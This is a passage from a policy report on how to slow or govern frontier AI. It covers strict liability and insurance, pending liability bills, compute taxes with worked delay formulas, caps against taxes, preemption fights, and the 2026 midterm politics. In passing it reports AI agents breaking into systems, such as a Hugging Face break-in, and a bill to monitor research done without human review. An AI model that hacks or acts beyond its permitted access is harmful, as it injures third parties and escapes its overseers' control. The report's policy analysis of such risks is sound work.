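| With punitive damages of $90 billion for the smaller accident | $10 billion | 100% |
| With punitive damages limited to nine times the victim's loss | $1.09 billion | 11% |

The last row matters because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the victim's loss would be constitutional. Weil's formula could produce an award of 900 times the loss. Courts give legislatures more leeway to set damages by statute, but an award of that size would face a challenge.

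The formula also requires an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which no existing test can reliably measure, a problem it shares with FRONTIER's standard. Doubling that estimate doubles the award. If the smaller accident had only a 5% chance of happening each year, the award would have to be $180 billion, more than the company owns.

### Will anyone insure it?

An insurer that has to pay for accidents will want to inspect its customers and charge the careless ones more, and there is some evidence that this prevents accidents. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in a 2011 paper that Michigan reduced leaks from underground fuel tanks by more than 20% when it made tank owners rely on private insurance instead of a public fund that paid for leaks.

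But insurers had seen thousands of leaking tanks, and nobody has a claims history for AI catastrophes. In 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, according to the Financial Times. Standard policy forms have offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. Specialist insurers do sell cover for narrower problems, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong information. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which is 0.03% of $1 trillion, though one source thought the real figure was much lower.

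A legislature could halt frontier AI training by requiring companies to carry more insurance than insurers will sell. Hurricane Katrina, one of the most expensive disasters insurers have ever faced, cost them roughly $100 billion in today's money, so they are unlikely to sell $500 billion of cover to one AI company. If a law required that much before a training run, a company that couldn't buy it could not lawfully start the run. Insurers would in effect decide which runs go ahead, as a permit office would. A requirement for $1 billion of cover would be easy to meet and would hardly affect the pace.

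### Proving that the model did it

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but victims must still show that the model caused their injuries. This should be feasible when an agent breaks into a hospital's computers and leaves records behind. It is much harder when a terrorist releases a virus two years after consulting several chatbots, textbooks and old research papers. If victims could prove causation in only half of such cases, the developer's expected payment in the earlier example would fall from $1 billion a year to $500 million.

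Courts may also decide that a criminal's deliberate act, rather than the model, was the legal cause of the harm. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue, so Weil wants companies to pay for that risk in cases where the victims survive.

Strict liability gives companies mixed reasons to keep good records, which help establish what happened. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses cases from industries including nuclear energy and aviation to argue that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. That is true when a company can defend itself by proving it was careful. Under strict liability, care is no defence, so a detailed log may only help the plaintiff prove causation. A strict liability law would therefore work better alongside a duty to keep logs.

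### Bills that would make developers pay

A Rhode Island bill from 2025, S 358, would hold developers strictly liable when a model injures someone other than its user by doing what would be a civil wrong or a crime if a human did it. The rule would apply if the user neither intended the conduct nor could have anticipated it. A developer could not avoid liability by proving that it had trained the model carefully, but it would owe nothing if the model had behaved as well as a careful person would. The bill did not pass that year.

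Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for other states, from the nonprofit that organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths, or serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
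- more than $1 billion of property damage within a year
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The deaths could come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a company's models. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, the total might include many separate deaths, such as from suicide or medical mistakes, if the victims' families could prove that the chatbot caused them.

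When several developers contributed to a model, victims could recover the full amount from any one of them, and the developers would then split the payment among themselves. A company that published its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving any version of it for five years. This rule would probably discourage open releases more than any other part of the bill. Businesses that only use or resell a model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to them.

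The bill covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and controls a model capable of catastrophic harm. A developer that had crossed that threshold once could not avoid liability by training later models with less compute, although it could avoid FRONTIER's audits and orders that way. The bill doesn't require insurance or include any form of Weil's punitive damages, so if a disaster caused more damage than the developer could pay for, most victims could go uncompensated. It also wouldn't apply to smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which are the best opportunities to make a company pay before a catastrophe.

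Several federal proposals cover smaller harms. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would treat AI systems as products (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). According to the National Law Review, people could sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises, as well as under strict liability. After the break-ins of 2026, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

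On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The SAFE AI Act, the December draft that would also let officials limit the growth of capabilities, takes a similar approach. Hashim and colleagues call its liability rules ambitious, because developers would answer for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer would be liable if an agent attacked a bank on its own while doing an innocent task, but the rule may not apply if a criminal told the model to attack the bank, because the user intended the attack.

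Other drafts would keep the negligence standard. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate draft from March 2026, would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators returned to a duty of care in September. A developer that met such a duty would not be liable for harm that happened anyway.

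### Bills that would protect developers

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) distinguishes between threatening companies with liability and rewarding them with immunity if they accept audits and disclose more. Illinois legislators considered a bill offering immunity, SB 3444. A developer whose model contributed to 100 deaths could have avoided liability if it had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill was weaker than ordinary negligence law because it could have protected companies that were careless but not reckless. WIRED reported that OpenAI backed the bill. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, by contrast, would not give developers a blanket exemption, though the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint never defines "severe risk".

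Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed narrower protection in 2025. According to NBC News, developers would be immune unless they acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct, and doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain responsible for advice they give with AI's help. Under another federal proposal, summarized by The Fulcrum, developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. If that rule applied to catastrophes, it would remove developers' liability for most terrorist attacks carried out with AI.

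### What nuclear power did about liability

Congress faced a similar choice over nuclear power in the 1950s. Manufacturers were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited total liability for an accident to $560 million, of which private insurers would pay $60 million and the government the rest. A government study that year estimated that a very bad accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, so $560 million would have covered as little as 8% of it.

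Congress has since replaced most of the government's share with a pooled fund. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every American reactor must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. In a serious accident, victims don't have to prove negligence. Congress would decide what to do about any damage above the limit.

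A law like this would do little to slow AI, because the cap removes liability for the largest losses, which a cautious company should fear most. The law's shared fund is more promising. If each of five frontier developers owed $20 billion after a catastrophe caused by any of them, victims would have $100 billion to draw on, and every company would have a reason to object to a competitor's recklessness.

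Removing the cap on liability doesn't ensure that a company can pay. Japanese law makes nuclear operators strictly liable without limit, but the owner of the Fukushima plant could not pay for the 2011 disaster on its own. The government kept the company out of bankruptcy and took control of it. An AI company that the economy depended on might expect similar treatment, which would weaken the threat of bankruptcy.

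### Would liability slow AI?

Liability can delay a release when waiting reduces the risk. Suppose another month of testing would lower the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.8%. Waiting saves the public $2 billion in expected harm but saves the developer only $200 million, because it can't lose more than $100 billion. If a month of lost sales costs $1 billion, the developer releases the model now. If punitive damages raised its expected savings from waiting to the full $2 billion, it would wait.

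Often, though, a company can reduce the risk without delaying release, for example by hiring more security staff or buying better monitoring. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as an incentive to find risks and build protections before release. Some of the money and computing power for this work would come from capabilities research, so progress might slow slightly.

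Strict liability would probably slow training less than release. A model that stays in-house has fewer ways to injure outsiders, and using it to design its successor injures no one who could sue. Liability could even encourage companies to keep their strongest models for research, though it would still make them more careful about giving unreleased agents internet access.

Lawsuits have held back other industries. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, blaming the cost of liability, and resumed after Congress barred most lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old. Fuel prices, recessions and a glut of used planes also contributed to the decline. In the 1980s, lawsuits claiming that a whooping-cough vaccine caused brain damage drove most American manufacturers out of that market,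 although later research largely refuted the claim. Congress responded with a compensation fund, paid for by a tax on each dose.

Companies in both industries faced regular claims and could estimate what they would pay the next year. With rare catastrophes, managers have no regular claims to remind them of their liability. Liability for everyday harms might therefore slow AI companies more than liability for a trillion-dollar disaster, even if the disaster accounts for most of the expected harm.

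### Objections

The most common objection is that strict liability would discourage innovation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) replies that developers would pay only for the harm they cause. That answer is incomplete, because developers don't collect all the benefits. If a model is worth $20 billion to the public, earns its developer $5 billion and causes $8 billion of expected harm, releasing it would benefit society overall but lose the company money. Defenders of strict liability can reply that the company could charge more, or that governments could subsidize especially useful models instead of making accident victims pay for them.

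According to a legal argument published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, if a careless developer injures a bystander who has no contract with it and the law does not hold the developer liable, the bystander bears the loss. This is a strong reason to hold careless developers liable. It is less decisive when the developer took every reasonable precaution, since then neither side did anything wrong, although the developer at least chose to take the risk and stood to profit.

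Other critics think courts should have a smaller role. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung treat liability as one of several tools, which can fill gaps until the government regulates frontier AI. Weil (2024) answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Under liability, a legislature also doesn't have to know which safeguards work, because companies have to find out. But lawsuits take years, and by the time a court rules on an accident, the company may be several generations of models ahead.

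Weil acknowledges that punitive damages could also backfire if companies prevented the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely, because the public would lose the warning those accidents provide. Weil would therefore base punitive damages largely on how much the measures that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe, with larger damages for a larger reduction. Judges and juries would have to estimate that reduction with evidence that comes mostly from the developer.

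## Taxes on training compute

A tax can charge a developer in advance for the risk that its model will hurt someone, while liability makes the developer pay after the harm has happened. The economist Arthur Pigou argued that the state should tax a harmful activity by the amount of harm it does to others. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2002) explains that a company that pays such a tax bears the full social cost of what it does.

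Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, is worth $1.1 billion to the developer and imposes $200 million of expected harm on everyone else. Without a tax the developer goes ahead, although society loses $100 million. A tax of $200 million would stop that run but not an otherwise identical one worth $1.5 billion, whose value exceeds its cost and expected harm combined.

### Taxes that raise money and taxes that slow AI

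Most AI taxes legislators have proposed are meant to raise money. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on chips, data-centre electricity and tokens (the pieces of text that models produce), among others, but none on training runs. No legislature appears to have considered a tax meant to slow training.

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would tax AI use, digital advertising and AI companies' excess profits. The money would pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares, giving the government a 50% stake. Neither bill had a co-sponsor in late September. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes another proposal,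 a token tax that would fund housing, infrastructure and care.

Other politicians want to tax data centres. Becker (2026) reports in *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* that Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, proposed a federal excise tax on them in August. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), Virginia has already approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. An electricity tax raises the cost of running chatbots as well as the cost of training.

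Some economists want a compute tax to slow automation rather than frontier AI progress. Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson calling such a tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation".

The proposals aimed at AI development itself come mainly from blogs and forums. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Mowshowitz suggests taxing training runs at a rate that rises with their size, so that the tax on a run ten times as large would be more than ten times as high. This would give developers a reason to build smaller models for everyday work. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes taxing all the computing a company uses for research and development. The tax would start above a threshold that exempts small companies and rise towards a hard cap. *Data Taxation*, a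 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes taxing training data instead.

A charge could also depend on how dangerous a model is. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) gives the formula T = R × M, where R is the revenue from an AI system and M is its degree of misalignment, from 0 to 1. The tax would range from nothing for a perfectly aligned system to all of the revenue from a completely misaligned one. But nobody can measure M well enough to calculate the tax. A model that a company keeps for its own research would also go untaxed, however dangerous it was, because it earns no revenue.

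### How much time a tax buys

A tax at rate t multiplies the price of compute by 1 + t, so a 100% tax (t = 1) doubles it. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly developers respond to the price. If e is constant, the tax divides the amount of compute they use by (1 + t)^e. When e is 1, doubling the price halves the amount they use.

Effective compute, meanwhile, grows by a factor of G each year. The delay is the time this growth takes to make up for the lost compute:

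delay in years = e × ln(1 + t) / ln(G)

Outside estimates put G at 24 to 30, though Kaplan's disclosure suggests it may be lower. With G at 20 and e at 1, a 100% tax delays progress by 0.69/3.00 = 0.23 years, or about 12 weeks. The table gives the delay in weeks for other values, with G still at 20.

| Tax rate | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 100% | 6 | 12 | 24 |
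| 500% | 16 | 31 | 62 |
| 1,900% | 26 | 52 | 104 |

A constant 100% tax puts developers 12 weeks behind in the first year, and they are still 12 weeks behind in the tenth, because effective compute keeps growing at the same rate from a lower starting point. The tax therefore delays each stage of progress without lengthening it. That would not achieve what felipecalerof wants from a slowdown, which is a longer period when models are advanced enough to teach safety researchers a lot but are not yet catastrophic.

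The same tax also causes a shorter delay when progress is faster. If AI systems did enough of the research to double the speed of progress, G would be 400 and the delay would shrink to six weeks. A waiting period, by contrast, holds back more progress when progress is faster.

To keep slowing progress, the tax has to keep rising. With e at 1 and G at 20, halving the pace of progress would require the price including tax to grow about 4.5-fold a year relative to the pre-tax price. Starting from zero, the tax would reach about 350% after one year, 1,900% after two and 8,800% after three, a schedule few legislatures would keep to.

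A charge of a fixed number of dollars per operation would at least become a larger percentage of the price of computing as that price fell. If the price halved every two years, a charge that started at 100% would reach 400% after four years, and the delay it caused would grow from 12 weeks to 28.

The formula assumes that the tax doesn't affect research on algorithmic efficiency. That is roughly right for a tax on the final training run, but a tax on all research computing would also make experiments more expensive. If developers ran fewer experiments and efficiency improved fourfold a year instead of sixfold, G would fall from 20 to about 13. Developers would then lose roughly another seven weeks every year, so the broader tax would slow progress much more.

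The formula also assumes that chip sellers don't cut their prices. Factories can't change their output quickly, so if a tax covered all AI chips, sellers might accept lower profits to keep selling the same number. Developers would then pay little more than before and use nearly as much compute. A tax on training alone would be harder for sellers to offset, because the chips could be used for running models for customers instead.

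### Would companies simply pay?

An elasticity of 1 describes a company with a fixed budget, which can buy half as much when the price doubles. But a company that expects very large profits can raise more money from investors and cut back less. At an elasticity of 0.1, a 100% tax delays frontier AI progress by little more than a week. Competition also discourages companies from cutting back, since any company that trained less would fall behind rivals that paid the tax and carried on.

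A constant tax would gradually restrain developers less, according to felipecalerof's essay, because they are likely to become willing to pay more as AI grows more valuable. The essay presents this as an advantage over a fixed cap, because allowing some growth creates a smaller overhang of unused computing power.

A tax on only final training runs would be especially easy to afford. According to felipecalerof, these runs use only about 10% of research and development compute, though that figure rests mainly on one estimate for one company in one year. At that share, a company that spends $10 billion on this compute would owe $1 billion under a 100% tax on its final runs.

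The tax system currently encourages AI investment. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and that the breaks supporting the AI boom include faster write-offs for investment. A modest compute tax might only offset such subsidies, but it would reach companies that a profits tax misses. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable.

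### When a cap works better than a tax

A government could instead limit the amount of compute directly. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a tax and a cap could achieve the same result if officials knew everything about costs and benefits. When officials are uncertain, a badly chosen cap imposes too much or too little cost on companies, while a badly chosen tax leads them to do too much or too little of the harmful activity.

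Regulators may set a tax or a cap at the wrong level. In Weitzman's analysis, a tax does better under this uncertainty when the cost of each further cut rises more steeply than the harm from each additional unit of the regulated activity, and a cap does better when the harm rises more steeply.

If every additional 10^26 operations did $100 million of harm, a tax of the same amount would give developers an incentive to do only the training that was worth more to them than the harm it caused. Officials could set this tax without knowing what the training was worth to developers. To set a cap, they would have to guess, and they might forbid useful models or allow wasteful ones.

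Suppose that training is harmless up to 10^27 operations and catastrophic beyond that. Officials set a tax they expect to keep the largest run at 8 × 10^26. If the leading developer has twice the budget they assumed, it trains with 1.6 × 10^27 operations and crosses the threshold. Under a cap, the same misjudgment would have reduced the developer's profit but caused no catastrophe. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Officials who offer a price for each flight can't be sure of getting enough planes, and too few would mean disaster.

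Climate change is close to the opposite case, since greenhouse gases build up slowly and one year's emissions add only a little to the damage. Newell and Pizer found in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price on emissions would bring several times the net benefit of a limit on their quantity. People therefore have good reason to prefer a tax if they expect AI's harms to grow gradually, and a cap if they fear a point of no return. felipecalerof would use both, a cap to guard against catastrophe and a tax to give society more time to adapt to gradual change.

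Kaplow and Shavell object that Weitzman compared a cap only with a tax at a single fixed rate. A cap is equivalent to an extreme tax that is zero up to the limit and infinite above it. Officials could choose a schedule between a fixed rate and a cap, with a tax that rises with the expected harm. This objection is strong for AI because nobody knows where a danger threshold lies. If it could be anywhere between 10^26 and 10^28 operations, expected harm rises across the whole range, and the tax should rise with it.

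But the right tax might then be enormous. If a training run adds one percentage point to the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the tax should be $100 billion, which few if any companies would pay. Someone who thinks the run adds only a hundredth of a percentage point would charge $1 billion. Legislators would have to agree on how dangerous AI is before they could set the rate.

Developers may also disagree with officials about the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is more optimistic than the public and whose beliefs officials can't observe. If the government charges for damage after it happens, a developer that puts the risk at a tenth of the public's estimate expects to pay only a tenth as much. Charging in advance helps, but in the model it can lead the developer to test too much on the public. Staged approval, in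 which officials first allow a limited trial and then decide on full release, does better. The model covers the release of an AI system but not the danger of training one.

### Tradable allowances

Governments can combine a cap with a price by issuing a fixed number of allowances and letting companies trade them, as some do for carbon emissions. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes this for the computing used to run models. The scheme is meant to make AI more efficient and would not limit training.

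Tradable compute allowances would work badly as a safety limit on training. A tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, but, as felipecalerof points out, an operation at a leading developer is not interchangeable with one at a start-up. If five companies each had allowances for 10^26 operations, one could buy the rest and train a single model with 5 × 10^26. The total would stay within the cap, but the largest model would use five times as much compute. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* argues more generally that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes.

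A commenter on *Data Taxation* raises a similar problem with the comparison to carbon, arguing that the first company to reach a new level of capability adds most of the risk. The commenter suggests basing the levy on a developer's distance from the frontier. That would slow the leaders but make it cheaper for everyone else to catch up.

### Moving the work or changing it

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo warned, in comments reported by the business news site PYMNTS, that heavy taxation could push AI development overseas. A developer that spent $5 billion on training would save $5 billion by avoiding a 100% tax. As with permits, Congress could reduce this incentive by applying the tax to any model sold to Americans. Mowshowitz notes that officials could check whether anyone had paid the tax on a model already in use. They could not do this for a model that a foreign laboratory kept to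 itself.

Companies that stayed could spend more on things the tax didn't cover, such as better data, more researchers or letting a finished model work longer on each question. Mowshowitz argues that a fixed tax on each use of a model would instead encourage developers to build the most powerful model possible, so that every use was worth the tax.

A badly defined tax is easier to avoid. Leahey (2026) points out that Kelly's bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. A 10-megabyte video would count as 1,000 units, while a one-page mathematical proof that took hours of computing might count as one. Counting operations would be more accurate, but a company could still label its research computing as serving customers. felipecalerof suggests checking a company's figures by subtracting the computing that serves customers from the total it owns, though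 this works only if the company reports the customer figure honestly.

Some critics oppose slowing AI at all. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that automation will lower prices and create jobs, and that governments should help workers adapt instead. Restrepo also pointed out that a general compute tax would slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. A tax limited to the leading developers' research would spare most existing uses.

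### Depending on the money

Revenue makes a tax easier to pass. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can approve tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, whereas most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. But a government that comes to rely on the revenue has a reason to keep the taxed activity going.

If e is 2, for example, a compute tax raises the most money at a rate of 100%. Increasing the rate to 300% would double the delay from 24 weeks to 48 but cut revenue by a quarter, so a finance ministry would want to stop at 100%.

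The bills in Congress would create that interest from the start. Kelly's fund would begin with $30 billion of public money and have to repay it over time, largely from taxes on technology companies. Sanders's bill would give the government half of each large AI company and pay dividends to the public, so a law that slowed those companies could also reduce voters' dividends.

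## The politics of binding rules from 2024 to December 2026

In September 2024 one governor's veto stopped SB 1047. By December 2026 members of both parties in Congress had drafted bills that would let officials block a model, and the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for limits. But Congress had passed none of the bills, and for much of that time the most prominent argument in Washington was about how to stop the states from regulating AI at all.

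### The campaign to override state laws

Federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. AI companies favor preemption because they would have one set of rules to follow instead of fifty. People who want stronger rules worry that it would shut out state legislatures, the only ones in the US that have passed any.

The campaign to block state AI laws began with two failures in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Later that year Republicans gave up on attaching a similar measure to the annual defence bill, according to the headline *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some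 federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But an executive order can't repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that month, and Illinois passed its audit law the next summer.

In 2026 supporters of preemption started offering more in return for it.

| Date | Proposal | What would happen to state laws | Federal rules in return |
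|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | No AI-specific laws for ten years | Almost none |
| March 2026 | White House framework | One national standard | "Minimally burdensome" ones |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | No laws on model development for three years | Disclosure and licensed auditors |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Licensed auditors and emergency orders |
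| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Overridden | A duty of care and a power to block releases |
| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Stronger state laws survive | Licensed auditors |

Few people were happy with the June offer. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor into a ceiling. NetChoice, a tech industry group, liked much of the bill but thought the audits were too aggressive and might expose trade secrets.

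The draft's wording was part of the trouble. The bill would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development" of a model, and Bullock points out that no earlier statute uses that phrase, so nobody could predict how courts would read it. He thinks most AI safety groups would have dropped their opposition if the bill had clearly replaced only the three state frontier laws with stronger federal versions.

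The negotiators' draft in September offered the most. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan, the senators in charge were John Thune, the Republican leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Days later, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations told the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. The signers ranged from Public Citizen on the left to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

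By November the supporters of state laws had the better bargaining position. On 19 November, sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan announced that FRONTIER would leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act took the same approach. The election may not have caused the change, since Trahan had faced pressure over preemption since the spring. The change also gave Republicans and industry less reason to support the bill, because preemption was the main thing they got out of the original deal. Obernolte is not a sponsor of the new version.

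### Mythos and the summer's incidents

Anthropic's Mythos model influenced some of the most important policymakers. Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months, and Bullock reports that Trahan cited Mythos's hacking abilities as the reason for joining him. Officials who had dismissed such risks were soon discussing an agency to approve models.

The July break-in at Hugging Face had a similar effect. The next month Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a bill to monitor how much AI research AI systems can do by themselves. In their announcement, Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they complain that no federal agency had advance visibility into the incident. The bill would let federal evaluators ask developers how much of their research happens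 without human review. It would not slow anyone down, but it would give officials information they would need to impose a waiting period or a limit on growth.

Whitesides could point to an event from the month before, whereas SB 1047's supporters in 2024 could only describe what a future model might do. Even so, sponsors naturally cite whatever makes their bills sound urgent.

### Pressure from inside the companies

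In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. They were asking for the ability to slow down, which people can support without agreeing that it is time to do so.

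In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. The ARI letter cites "multiple whistleblower accounts" alongside the summer's incidents as grounds for binding standards. A resignation is harder to dismiss as marketing than a chief executive's warning, but it doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

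The chief executives followed on 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at ten in the morning, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work. By then, legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI.

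They repeated the call on 30 November, when Amodei published his plan for a waiting period. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which companies would prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. But eleven weeks after the first appeal, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement.

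The companies' political spending has not always matched their statements. Brockman, who signed the November memo, is also one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future, a political network that campaigns for light regulation.

### Polls and the midterm elections

Most Americans think AI is bad for society, according to an October poll cited in *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). In an exit poll on 3 November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that even more named government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The question also combined AI with data centres, which people may dislike because of their electricity bills.

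The clearest votes were on local ballot measures, and data centres lost 40 of 41 across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres also helped shape key congressional races. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If that happened, county and state officials worried about water and electricity might slow frontier AI before Congress did.

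Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms, which gives Trump an opposition Congress for his last two years (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in the House. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes, but that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely.

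### What the political money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy. One of them, Leading the Future, supports a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each.

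Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to a related nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections. The nonprofit opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that $21.3 million of it went to a single race in New York. Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, lost that race despite about $15 million of help from Public First. Leading the Future could not easily call his defeat a success, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

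After that the industry's side grew cautious. Just before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest general-election expense was $4.8 million to support a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes Altman as saying in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

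*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million spent by the industry's side and $44.4 million by groups that want more regulation, so these results don't show voters defeating the bigger spender. Another tracker puts the combined total at $79 million. Gage also warns that most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost nearly everywhere, which makes the effect of the money hard to separate from the national swing against the party.

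The Democrats Public First backed won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. That should worry supporters of binding rules, because they still need Republican votes in Congress even though Democrats gained a majority.

### The case against binding rules

**China.** Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having similar doubts in September, and Sacks spent that weekend arguing that an American slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian countries, which he puts at 6 to 12 months.

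A binding law would shorten that lead. If a 75-day waiting period delayed each generation by 25 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month lead would be gone after about seven generations. The objection is therefore strongest against the laws that would slow AI most, and weakest against a rule that delays only public release.

Supporters reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, since they depend partly on American models and chips. They can also argue that a lead is worth having only if the leader uses it, and that the best use is taking time to make AI safe. Neither reply helps once the lead is gone, because the United States would then need an agreement with China or have to speed up again.

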